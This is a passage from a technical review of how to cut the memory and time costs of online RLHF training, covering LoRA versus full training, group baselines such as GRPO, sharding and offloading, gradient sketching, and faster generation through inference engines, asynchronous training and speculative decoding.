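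That conclusion is too strong, because Yin and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00001, for every method. If LoRA needs about ten times the rate that suits full training, a shared rate puts it at a disadvantage, and the other rates they listed for LoRA were all lower. Their results are also noisy. Rank 16 scored 43.9%, better than rank 32, and several of the tests have only 30 questions. They did not run full training on their 7-billion-parameter model, so the gap of 2.4 points comes from one small model with a setting that probably did not suit LoRA. The study does show that a laboratory can easily get poor results from LoRA by reusing settings meant for another method.

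Kazakov and Javat, at Bahçeşehir University in Istanbul, found a more dramatic failure. They trained Qwen 3 8B on hard mathematics problems with GRPO, keeping the learning rate and the amount of data fixed while they varied the rank:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 79.3% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 78.1% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 77.3% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.1% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 4.7% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2.3% |
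| Full training | 77.3% |

Thinking Machines had trained the same model at rank 128 without collapse, but had chosen a learning rate for each case. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the whole combination of settings and accept that tuning each rank separately could move the point of failure. This matters less for a laboratory that is short of memory, because the ranks that failed use the most memory and the low ranks did as well as full training.

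In their other experiment, on logic puzzles, LoRA at rank 8 scored 11.8% and full training scored 19.1%. They ran each method only once, and full training on the mathematics problems varied a lot between runs (73.2% on average over three, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points). The seven-point difference could be luck, or it could mean that LoRA's success in mathematics does not extend to every task. More runs would be needed to tell.

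A LoRA variant called DoRA may be a safer choice than standard LoRA. It learns the size and direction of each column of a weight matrix separately, and at rank 8 it adds only about 5% to the number of trainable parameters. DoRA scored 46.6% in Yin and colleagues' main comparison, above full training. In Kazakov and Javat's mathematics experiment, it averaged 74.4% over three runs, about the same as full training. On the puzzles, it scored 16.6%, between LoRA and full training.

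*SRPO* (2026), which introduces a method for training on long tasks, reports a smaller gap than either of these studies. LoRA at rank 128 reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full training on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, using 34% of the GPU memory. Full training scored 73.3%, so the difference is less than two percentage points on a 30-question test.

All of these experiments used rewards that a program could check. Direct comparisons of LoRA and full training on human preferences are much rarer. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) reports that PPO with LoRA ran on two A100 GPUs instead of eight and worked well even without the KL penalty. The adapter itself seems to limit the policy's drift. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment with PPO on LLaMA-7B in which LoRA matched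 or slightly beat full training on human feedback. The laboratories that most need to know whether LoRA is good enough often cannot afford to check. Santacroce and colleagues found full PPO too expensive to run even once for comparison, and Kazakov and Javat could afford full training on only one of their three base models.

Even if LoRA scored as well as full training, it would not suit every alignment researcher. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, compares the weights of models trained both ways. LoRA changed the weights about seven times less than full training did, and left the embedding and output layers unchanged. This may be an advantage for someone who wants a better-behaved model. But someone who uses LoRA to study RLHF's side effects, or its effects on a model's internal workings, would be studying a different kind of change than full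 training makes. Their results might not apply to a company's model if all of its weights were trained.

### Doing without the value model and the reward model

For researchers who do need full training, the value model, with its 112 GB, is the first thing to remove. (With LoRA on a shared model, it accounts for only about 1.4 GB, so there is little memory to gain.)

The value model exists to provide a baseline, a prediction to subtract from the reward. Online methods raise or lower the probability of an answer $y$ in proportion to its reward $r$, by following the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y)$. If all rewards are positive, every answer gets pushed up, good or bad, and only the differences in how hard it is pushed carry information. Subtracting a baseline $b$ makes the update much less noisy. It does not change the average update as long as $b$ does not depend on the answer itself:

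$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big(b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big) = b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The baseline therefore doesn't have to come from a trained model. If the policy writes $G$ answers to the same prompt, the average reward of the other $G-1$ answers will do. This is the leave-one-out baseline. For answer $i$ it gives the advantage:

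$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

GRPO uses the average $m$ of the whole group instead, including answer $i$. The two are almost the same. The other rewards add up to $Gm - r_i$, so:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{Gm - r_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - m)$$

The leave-one-out advantage is the distance from the group average multiplied by a constant, which is 4/3 for four answers. The constant has the same effect as a slightly higher learning rate. Standard GRPO then also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a reward model gives four answers the scores 3, 1, 0 and 0. The group average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.22:

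| Reward | Average of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage | Reward minus group average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 2 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.33 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.82 |
| 0 | 1.33 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.82 |

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn small differences in score into large advantages. If the scores were 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, the best and worst answers would get advantages of 1.41 and −1.41, nearly as strong as those in the table. With a learned reward model, such small differences may be mostly noise. Lambert describes a proposal called Dr. GRPO that leaves out this division. Its advantages are the same as the leave-one-out ones apart from a constant factor. He adds that the division can also be useful, since it gives more weight to hard problems that only one or two answers solve.

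Both baselines need several answers to every prompt, which takes generation time. They also give every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas a value model allows a different advantage for each token. And the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward, which is common when a program marks answers right or wrong. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ answers get the same mark is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem it solves 90% of the time, eight answers will all get the same mark in 43% of cases.

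In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid generating groups of answers that all receive the same score. A small additional model learns during training to predict how often the policy will solve each problem, and the policy answers only those with a predicted success rate between 20% and 80%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy rose from 37.9% to 39.4% for practically the same computing time. DAPO, an existing method that generates extra answers and then discards the useless groups, reached 39.8% but took 1.7 times as long. Identical scores are rarer in RLHF, because a reward model seldom gives two different answers exactly the same score.

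*LoGRA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does without both the value model and the groups. It generates one answer per prompt and uses a running average of all recent rewards as the baseline. But this average ignores how hard each prompt is, so a mediocre answer to an easy prompt will usually score above the baseline, and an excellent answer to a very hard one may score below it.

Replacing the reward model with a checking program saves another 14 GB, but this only suits some research questions. No program can check whether an answer is kind, honest about its uncertainty or helpful to the person who asked, so alignment researchers who switch to verifiable rewards to save memory usually end up studying a different topic.

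### Splitting, moving and rounding

Sharding splits the data for one model across several GPUs instead of copying all of it to each. The ZeRO method of Rajbhandari and colleagues does this in three stages. Stage 1 splits the optimizer data, stage 2 also splits the gradients, and stage 3 also splits the weights. On eight GPUs, a model in training takes 5.5 bytes per parameter on each GPU at stage 1, 3.75 at stage 2 and 2 at stage 3. A 7-billion-parameter PPO run that needs 252 GB in total takes about 32 GB per GPU at stage 3. Stage 3 adds communication, because the GPUs have to collect each layer's weights from one another whenever they use that layer. Kutalev and Markoff used stage 2 for their 7-billion-parameter models and needed stage 3 only at 29 billion.

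Offloading moves data from the GPU to the computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper and usually larger. The reference and reward models are obvious candidates, since PPO uses them only briefly, to assess finished answers. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, offloaded both in an open reproduction of an early OpenAI experiment. Their largest policy had 6.9 billion parameters, and they used eight H100 GPUs with ZeRO stage 2.

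They had to do this to fit in GPU memory. At stage 2, a policy and value model of that size take about 52 GB on each GPU, and full copies of the two frozen models would add about 28 GB. The total of about 79 GB would leave almost nothing on an 80 GB card for activations or for generating text.

Huang and colleagues show that eight large GPUs are enough to run full PPO, with a value model and without LoRA, at nearly 7 billion parameters. They repeated their runs with four random seeds, and their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models produced better summaries than the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. But the task needed relatively little memory, because the policy summarised Reddit posts of at most 512 tokens and the human-written summaries had no more than 53 tokens. Long answers would have quickly used up the memory that offloading had freed.

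Offloading the optimizer data saves far more GPU memory than offloading the frozen models, because it takes up 12 of the 16 bytes per trained parameter, or 168 of PPO's 252 GB. Yin and colleagues offloaded it in their experiments. The computer then needs enough system memory to hold this data, and each update takes longer because data has to move between the GPU and the rest of the machine. This slowdown may matter less in online training than in supervised training. In Santacroce and colleagues' LoRA run, updates took 8% of the time, so doubling their length would have lengthened the run by only 8%.

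Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A frozen 7-billion-parameter model takes 3.5 GB at 4 bits, compared with 14 GB at 16 bits. Ordinary training doesn't work on 4-bit weights, because small updates would be lost to rounding. QLoRA avoids this problem by quantizing only the frozen weights and training 16-bit adapters. According to *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026), QLoRA made it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one GPU without losing performance. The weights of a model that size take about 33 GB at 4 bits.

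Quantization would reduce the fixed memory for PPO on one shared 7-billion-parameter model from 17 GB to about 6 GB, leaving most of a 24 GB card for activations and generation. It would also slow computation, because the GPU has to convert the weights back to higher precision each time it uses them. The rounding makes the starting model slightly worse, and the claim of equal performance comes from supervised fine-tuning. In online training, the quantized policy generates its own training data, so its errors could have effects that supervised experiments would not reveal.

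### Compressing the gradients

LoGRA, which Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA published in October 2026, saves memory by compressing the gradient rather than restricting which parameters can change. It still updates the model's own weights.

The gradient $G$ of a weight matrix is as large as the matrix itself. LoGRA multiplies it by a random matrix $A$ to get a much smaller "sketch", and later uses the same random matrix to expand the sketch into an update:

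$$S = G A^{\top}, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, S A$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $G$ has 4,096 rows and columns and $A$ has 64 rows, the sketch needs 1 MiB instead of 64 MiB. The entries of $A$ are random signs, scaled so that $A^{\top}A$ is on average the identity matrix, and $SA$ therefore equals the true gradient on average. The software never has to build the full gradient, because it can apply $A$ to a layer's inputs before it calculates the sketch. It normally draws a new $A$ for every step, so the updates can add up to a change that no single low-rank adapter could represent.

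Any single update is a rough approximation. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the expanded sketch and the true gradient, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.05 with 4 rows in $A$ and 0.35 with 256. To keep a bad update from doing damage, LoGRA estimates how much each step would change the policy's next-token probabilities and shrinks the step if that change exceeds a limit. The predicted change grows with the square of the step size, so LoGRA halves a step whose predicted change is four times the limit.

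The main experiments used mathematics problems and one machine with eight 80 GB H100 GPUs, four for training and four for generation. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Policy | Method | Memory per training GPU | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | full gradients | 9.2 GiB | 63.8% |
| 1.5 billion | LoGRA | 7.2 GiB | 67.9% |
| 7 billion | full gradients | 31.8 GiB | 72.5% |
| 7 billion | LoGRA | 17.3 GiB | 72.3% |
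| 27 billion | full gradients | out of memory | none |
| 27 billion | LoGRA | 51.5 GiB | 71.5% |

At 7 billion parameters, LoGRA cut average memory use by 46% without reducing accuracy or speed. Peak memory fell by less, from 31.9 to 22.3 GiB. In a separate run on reasoning puzzles, a 27-billion-parameter model trained for more than 1,100 steps, and its score on held-out problems rose from 39.7% to 62.9%.

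Full-gradient training failed at 27 billion parameters partly because of how the experiment divided the GPUs between generation and training. At 16 bytes per parameter, the policy needs 432 GB, which is more than the 320 GB on four GPUs but less than the 640 GB on all eight. Full-gradient training might have fitted if the experiment had alternated between generation and training on all eight GPUs, though it would have run more slowly.

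Zhang and colleagues also compared LoGRA with LoRA on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both at rank 256. LoRA was slightly more accurate when the model had one attempt at each problem (70.5% against 68.5%, within the variation between runs), but it used 13.2 GiB of memory on average, compared with 7.2 GiB for LoGRA. LoRA's figure is surprisingly high, because LoRA should need less memory than full training, which took only 9.2 GiB for the same model in the main experiment. The difference is probably due to how they set up LoRA in this test. By the usual count, a low-rank adapter on a 27-billion-parameter model would also fit easily on the same machine, so LoGRA mainly helps researchers who do not want to limit training to an adapter.

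The 27-billion-parameter runs had no value model and no reward model, because a program checked the answers. RLHF would add a reward model of the same size, which takes 54 GB, or 13.5 GB on each of the four training GPUs. With LoGRA's peak of about 58 GB, this would still fit on an 80 GB card. A KL penalty would also require a separate reference model, at another 13.5 GB per GPU, because LoGRA changes the original weights and has no adapter to switch off. The total would then exceed 80 GB, so one of the frozen models would have to move to CPU memory.

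## Why generation is slow and what speeds it up

In most published measurements, generation takes between half and nine tenths of the time in online training. The GPU has to read all of the policy's weights from memory for every token it generates, and it can share each read among many tokens only by generating many answers at once. The second premise of the cost argument is therefore correct, but its importance depends on the length of the answers. Generation can shrink to a minor part of the work when answers are short and the software is good, but it still takes nearly all of the time when reasoning answers run to tens of thousands of tokens.

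### One reading of the weights per token

To produce a token, a model multiplies the data for the current position by each of its weight matrices. The weights do not fit in the small, fast memory beside the GPU's arithmetic units, so the GPU has to read them from its main memory each time.

To generate each token, a 7-billion-parameter policy must read 14 GB of weights from memory. An A100 GPU reads about 2 TB per second, so a token takes at least 7 milliseconds and a 1,000-token answer at least 7 seconds. The arithmetic takes only about 0.045 milliseconds per token, because each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, or 14 billion operations in total, and an A100 can perform up to 312 trillion per second. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

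*Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) puts both limits into one lower bound on the time $t$ per token:

$$t \;\geq\; \max\left(\frac{W + K}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\; \frac{2NB}{\text{peak arithmetic speed}}\right)$$

$W$ is the size of the weights in bytes, $K$ is the size of the KV cache, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $B$ is the number of answers the GPU generates at once.

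Assessing the finished answer takes a single pass, so the GPU reads the weights only once, and arithmetic limits the speed. At full speed, an A100 could assess the answer in about 0.05 seconds, or assess it and calculate the gradients in about 0.14 seconds. Real programs run well below these speeds, but the gap between these times and the 7 seconds for generation is wide enough to explain why assessment and training are comparatively quick. It also explains much of offline DPO's speed.

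Newer GPUs have the same imbalance. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that an H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Writing a single answer with 16-bit weights uses one operation for each byte read.

### Writing many answers at once

Once the GPU has read a weight, it can use it for every answer in a batch, so reading the weights takes 7 milliseconds whether the policy is writing one answer or 64. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured one copy of its policy writing 103 tokens per second when it had a single answer to write and 1,453 when it had 24.

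The KV cache limits how far this can go. For each token, the cache holds two vectors (a key and a value) per attention head in every layer:

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times L \times n \times d \times 2$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $n$ is the number of heads with their own cached data, $d$ is the length of each vector, and the last 2 is the number of bytes in a 16-bit number. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, 32 heads and vectors of length 128, so its cache takes about 0.5 MB per token. For 64 answers of 1,024 tokens, the cache takes about 34 GB, more than twice as much as the weights. An 80 GB card that holds only the policy has room for about 120 such answers, or three answers of 32,768 tokens.

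The GPU also has to read each answer's own cache at every step, and batching does not let the answers share these reads. When the 64 answers are nearly complete, reading their caches adds 17 milliseconds per step to the 7 for the weights. Steps average about 16 milliseconds, so the whole batch takes about 16 seconds. Writing the same answers one after another would take almost 8 minutes, so batching makes generation about 29 times faster, not 64.

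Many newer models let several attention heads share cached data. Singh puts the cache of Llama 3 8B at 0.13 MB per token, a quarter of that of Llama 2 7B, so an answer of 32,768 tokens needs about 4 GB of cache instead of 17 GB.

A shortage of memory also slows generation. The value model and the optimizer data take up memory that the cache could use, so the policy has to generate fewer answers at once. This is why Santacroce and colleagues' Hydra-RLHF saved time as well as memory. In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) blame the same problem for slow generation in older RLHF programs that kept all four models on the same GPUs.

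### How much of the time generation takes

OpenRLHF is a free program for online training. When its developers profiled PPO with Llama 2 7B on A100 GPUs, generation took 80% of the time. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports higher shares for 32-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics and code at ByteDance. Three studies from 2026 used smaller models. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues) used Llama 3.1 8B for training, *EfficientRollout* (Kim, Lee and colleagues) profiled Qwen2.5 7B, and *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues) used Qwen3 8B at NVIDIA.

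| Model | GPUs | Maximum answer length | Share of time in generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | A100 | not stated | 80% |
| 32 billion parameters, code | not stated | 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| 32 billion parameters, mathematics | not stated | 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| 32 billion parameters | not stated | 32,000 tokens or more | above 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 A40 | several settings | 64–82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 A100 | 8,000 tokens | 58–71% |
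| Qwen3 8B | 32 GB200 | not stated | 65–72% |

Answer length explains much of the variation. In the runs with Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose with the maximum answer length. The share can also rise during a single run, since reasoning models tend to produce longer answers as training goes on. In work by He and colleagues, the average answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 steps.

The share of time spent on generation also depends on the software. Hu and colleagues timed each stage in OpenRLHF and in their own tuned version of Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat. With a 7-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, generation took 590 of 855 seconds in DeepSpeed-Chat (69%) and 263 of 471 seconds in OpenRLHF (56%). With a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, it took 33% of the time in DeepSpeed-Chat and 50% in OpenRLHF, yet OpenRLHF finished in less than half the time. DeepSpeed-Chat's share was lower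 there because its other stages were so slow, so a low share does not mean that a program generates quickly.

These shares give a rough idea of how much time an offline method saves. If generation takes a share $g$ of each step, a method that skips it finishes in $1-g$ of the time. It is about three times as fast when generation takes 65% of the step, five times as fast at 80%, and twenty times as fast at 95%. The saving is somewhat larger in practice because offline DPO also skips the reward and value models. It is smaller if the researcher has to generate the offline dataset instead of downloading one.

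Most of the highest figures come from reasoning tasks, but the answers that alignment researchers train on are often much shorter. Wang and colleagues found that in a million real chatbot conversations, the median answer had 378 tokens and 95% had no more than 1,373. At 7 milliseconds per token, an answer of 1,373 tokens takes about 10 seconds, while one of 16,000 takes almost 2 minutes.

### Waiting for the last answer

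In the standard loop, training cannot start until the policy has finished every answer in the batch. Kim and colleagues tracked one batch of 1,024 answers from Llama 3.1 8B on eight A100s. Half of the answers were complete after 10 seconds, 90% after 16 and 99% after 30. The last one took about 123 seconds. The eight GPUs therefore spent three quarters of the generation time on the last ten or so answers.

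The batch shrinks as answers finish, so the longest answers are generated with little benefit from batching. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, a single unfinished answer accounted for 46–82% of generation time. About 2% of their policy's answers were longer than 16,000 tokens, so a batch of 128 will contain at least one such answer about 94% of the time, and nearly every step has to wait for one.

Extra GPUs do little to shorten this wait. When Zhao and colleagues split the policy over eight A40s instead of two, the time per token for a single answer fell only from 15.4 to 9.6 milliseconds, because the GPUs had to exchange data for every token. With a batch of 128, the eight-way split was slower than the two-way split (30.9 milliseconds against 24.4). Their system therefore starts with small groups of GPUs, each generating a share of the answers, and merges the groups once few answers remain.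 This shortened a training step by up to 27%.

A simpler fix is to move unfinished answers between GPUs. Wang and colleagues describe a case where one copy of the policy had 24 answers left and another had one. Together they generated 1,556 tokens per second. Moving five answers from the first copy to the second raised the total to 2,180, because the second sped up from 103 to 765 tokens per second while the first hardly slowed down.

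Long answers waste more capacity in a large cluster than in a small laboratory, because GPUs that finish early sit idle while others are still generating. When He and colleagues monitored 64 GPUs, the first to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation stage. A researcher with one GPU has no other GPUs waiting, though generating a single answer still uses very little of that GPU's arithmetic capacity.

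### Inference engines

The most effective remedy, and the easiest to get, is an inference engine, a program built for generating text. Inference engines are far faster than libraries built for training models, which can also generate text. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Asynchronous RLHF* that vLLM, a free engine that many RLHF programs use, generated short answers with a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as Hugging Face's standard library.

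Much of the gain comes from better use of memory. Older software reserved enough cache for each answer to reach the maximum length, although most answers stop much earlier. Singh reports that this wasted 60–80% of the cache memory. vLLM allocates memory in small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, as each answer grows, and wastes less than 4%. The same card can therefore hold two to five times as many answers. vLLM also starts a new answer as soon as an old one finishes, instead of waiting for the whole batch. In online training, this helps only until the prompts for the current step run out, so training must still wait for the last answer to finish.

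If generation takes 90% of a step and an engine makes it 12 times as fast, the step takes 17.5% of its former time, a 5.7-fold speed-up. Generation then accounts for only 43% of the remaining time, so doubling its speed again would cut that time by just 21%. This is why the reported gains from later remedies are much smaller than those from the first.

When answers are short, an inference engine can reduce generation to a small share of the GPU time. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts, using one GPU for generation and three for training. Training took twice as long as generation, so generation used about a seventh of the total GPU time. The second premise is weak for this kind of task, which was a standard benchmark in RLHF research.

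A generation engine has its own memory needs. It stores the policy's weights in a different layout from the training library and, according to Noukhovitch and colleagues, also keeps precompiled instructions that must stay on the GPU. If training and generation share a GPU, the program either holds two copies of the policy or spends time switching between the two tasks.

### Training on slightly old answers

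Asynchronous training runs generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs. While one group of GPUs trains on the last batch of answers, the other generates the next batch with a copy of the policy that is one update old.

Noukhovitch and colleagues, most of them at Mila and the Université de Montréal, tested this with DPO on fresh answers. They trained a chatbot from Llama 3.1 8B on eight H100s, using one GPU for generation and seven for training. The asynchronous run took 38% less time than the synchronous one, and both models won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics using four GPUs. Asynchronous training took 129 minutes, compared with 218 for synchronous training, and reached slightly higher accuracy (52.6% against 52.2%). The asynchronous run used less than 9 GPU-hours. An earlier PPO run on similar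 hardware had taken 864 minutes, or about 58 GPU-hours, and reached 50.3%.

The comparisons slightly overstate the benefit of asynchronous training. In the chatbot experiment, the synchronous run left the generating GPU idle during training and the other seven idle during generation. In the four-GPU setup, the synchronous runs generated text with the slow standard library, so part of the asynchronous runs' gain came from vLLM. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that well-optimised synchronous programs would probably be faster than their own.

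The drawback of the extra speed is that the policy learns from answers written by an earlier version of itself. To measure the effect, Noukhovitch and colleagues had a 410-million-parameter policy generate between 1 and 64 batches at a time before training on them. With PPO, two batches at a time worked about as well as one, but quality fell steadily after that. Online DPO, which uses answers generated during training, was the most robust to older answers and the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at 64 batches. Larger policies were also more robust.

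In later experiments with GRPO, *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that training fails because old answers make some of the probability ratios in the update very large, so a few answers dominate it. The paper's correction lowers the learning rate when this happens, and it kept training stable with answers up to 128 steps old. *GAC* (2026) reports that uncorrected GRPO collapsed when answers were 32 steps old. With answers 16 steps old, Qwen3 8B scored 53.7% using GAC's correction, compared with 53.8% for training without delay, while other corrections lost four or five points.

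Old answers also make training harder to tune. In Song, Xu and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), the highest learning rate that kept training stable was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes. If the generating copy is refreshed every 16 updates instead of every 8, the highest stable rate falls by about half. A rate that is slightly too high may go unnoticed at first, because rewards can improve for a long time before they collapse. Lowering the rate may only delay the collapse. Finding a safe rate takes several trial runs, which are hardest to fit in for a laboratory with little computing time.

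Evidence on shorter delays is mixed. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *OPPO*, found that a delay of five steps slowed learning and left the final model worse. *DORA* (2026) argues that short delays are nearly harmless. In its data, answers that were one update old were correct 55.6% of the time and fresh ones 58.9%, but the gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Hard problems need longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives. This result shows that slightly old answers are no worse than fresh ones, but not that a policy learns equally well from them. A delay of one update does seem safe, since Noukhovitch and colleagues matched synchronous training with it on three tasks.

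### Overlapping the stages

OPPO, developed by Yan and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Carnegie Mellon, saves time in two other ways. First, it sends each answer to the reward model in pieces, typically of a few hundred tokens, while the policy is still generating the rest. When the answer is complete, the reward model has only the last piece left to process. This doesn't change the answers or rewards, so it has no effect on learning.

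OPPO also starts more answers than each training step uses. If a step uses 112 answers, OPPO might start 120, train on the first 112 to finish and carry the other eight over to the next step. This avoids most of the wait for long answers without discarding any. Part of each postponed answer comes from the older policy, so OPPO starts fewer extra answers once the reward stops improving.

On a question-answering task with human preferences, OPPO cut the training time of a 7-billion-parameter policy on eight H200s from 4,300 minutes to 2,300. For a 3-billion-parameter policy on eight A100s, it cut the time from 13,000 minutes to 5,200, or from about 1,730 GPU-hours to 690. Final rewards were the same with and without OPPO. Across four tests on four or eight GPUs, OPPO made training 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast.

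The baseline was PPO in Hugging Face's TRL library. A 2024 comparison by Hu and colleagues lists TRL's PPO as running without an inference engine. If that was still true in these tests, OPPO's speedup would be smaller against a program that uses one. The GPU-hours also show how much compute time a researcher can waste by choosing a convenient but slow program.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units to write several tokens for each reading of the weights:

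1. A cheap "drafter" guesses the next few tokens.
2. The policy reads all of the guesses in one pass, which takes little longer than writing one token when few answers are in progress.
3. The program accepts each guess with probability $\min(1, \pi/q)$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability under the policy and $q$ is its probability under the drafter.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from the policy's probabilities, adjusted to favour tokens that the drafter proposes too rarely.

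If the drafter gives a token a probability of 50% and the policy gives it 40%, the program accepts the token four out of five times the drafter proposes it, so the token appears 40% of the time. Because the answers have exactly the same distribution as if the policy had generated them alone, speculative decoding has none of the risks of training on old answers.

Iso and colleagues give an upper limit for the gain. If generation takes a share $R$ of each step and the policy gets $\alpha$ tokens per pass on average, the speed-up $S$ is at most:

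$$S \leq \frac{1}{R/\alpha + (1-R)}$$

In one of their experiments, $R$ was 0.72 and $\alpha$ was 2.77, which gives a limit of about 1.85. The measured speed-up for the whole step was 1.35, because drafting and checking take time too. Generation fell from 134 to 87 seconds per step, while the other stages took as long as before. In the other experiment, the whole step ran 1.41 times as fast.

Speculative decoding can also slow training down. In the first experiment, generation with five guesses at a time instead of three was slower than with no drafter. The speedup was larger when the drafter's training data matched the task. A drafter trained on general chat made generation 1.19 times as fast, while one trained on answers to the same mathematics problems made it 1.53 times as fast. Simple drafting from repeated word sequences made generation take up to twice as long.

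A drafter faces two problems in online training that it does not have in an ordinary chatbot service. The policy keeps changing, so a fixed drafter's guesses get worse. At the start of each step, the batch is so large that the arithmetic units are already busy, so checking guesses takes extra time. EfficientRollout, the system from Kim and colleagues, makes a new drafter at every step by rounding the current policy's weights to 4 bits, which takes one to three seconds. It starts drafting only when enough answers have finished. On eight A100s, it shortened steps by 7–16% with three models. With answers of up to 16,000 tokens and less randomness in sampling, the saving rose to 34%. With Llama 3.1 8B, a separately trained drafter made steps 26% longer.

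The rounded copy of a 7-billion-parameter policy takes about 3.5 GB. In *NgramRL*, Pandey, Park and colleagues (2026) avoid even that by drafting from the policy's earlier answers to the same prompt, stored in ordinary computer memory. They trained on two A100s at the University of California San Diego. Late in training, the policy wrote between 3.6 and 7.8 tokens per pass. Their main speed-up, 1.38 times, compares the system with a version in which the GPU waited for each lookup, so it doesn't measure the time saved over ordinary generation.

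Other attempts to reuse old answers have had very different results. In tests by He and colleagues, 75–95% of the tokens in an answer could come from earlier answers to the same prompt. Their system, which also balances the load between GPUs, ran up to 2.6 times as fast as existing ones. Kim and colleagues tested another method and saw no gain in generation speed. That method reuses only the beginning of an old answer, up to the point where the policy departs from it, whereas the other two can reuse a matching passage from anywhere. All of these methods depend on repeated prompts. Pandey and colleagues went through their prompts 15 times, and their drafter could not help on the first pass.

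### What helps on one to eight GPUs

Most of these remedies have worked on a single server, but some of them take memory or GPUs away from training:

| Remedy | Measured gain | Tested on | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | generation 12 times as fast | 7-billion-parameter model | a second copy of the policy, or switching |
| Asynchronous training | 38% less time | 8 H100 | at least two GPUs, careful tuning |
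| Early scoring and postponed answers | 44–64% less time | 4 or 8 GPUs | a program that can run both stages at once |
| Regrouping GPUs for long answers | up to 27% less time per step | 8 A40 | several GPUs with fast connections |
| Drafting with a 4-bit copy of the policy | 7–16% less time per step | 8 A100 | about 3.5 GB for 7 billion parameters |
| Drafting with a trained model | 26–29% less time per step | 32 GB200 | a drafter suited to the task, extra memory |

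The speedups from speculative decoding and asynchronous training do not multiply. Iso and colleagues found that speculative decoding made steps 1.35 times as fast in synchronous training but only 1.24 times as fast in asynchronous training, where most generation already ran in parallel with training.

For a researcher with one GPU, an inference engine is by far the most important speedup. Asynchronous training isn't possible on one GPU because it needs separate GPUs for generation and training. Two 24 GB cards are enough for a 7-billion-parameter policy if training uses LoRA on a shared model. One card can hold the 15 to 17 GB of models and adapters, with some space left for activations. The other can hold the 14 GB of weights for generation, which leaves 10 GB for the key-value cache. That is enough for about 75 answers of 1,000 tokens if the model uses the smaller kind of cache.

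Full training makes it harder to set a card aside for generation. PPO needs 252 GB, which a laboratory with eight 80 GB cards can spread over seven at 36 GB each, leaving one for generation. With only four cards, the three used for training would have to hold 84 GB each, which exceeds their capacity. The laboratory would then have to offload data to ordinary memory or have all four cards alternate between training and generation.

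### The engineering behind the loop

An online run has to coordinate several programs, whereas an offline DPO run is a single training program that reads a file. In the common arrangement Lambert describes, one tool (often Ray) passes data between a training library and an inference engine such as vLLM. OpenRLHF adds DeepSpeed, which splits and offloads the models that are not generating. After every update, the system has to copy the new weights into the inference engine. In Hu and colleagues' tests, copying took 4 seconds of a 471-second run at 7 billion parameters and 112 of 4,489 seconds at 70 billion.

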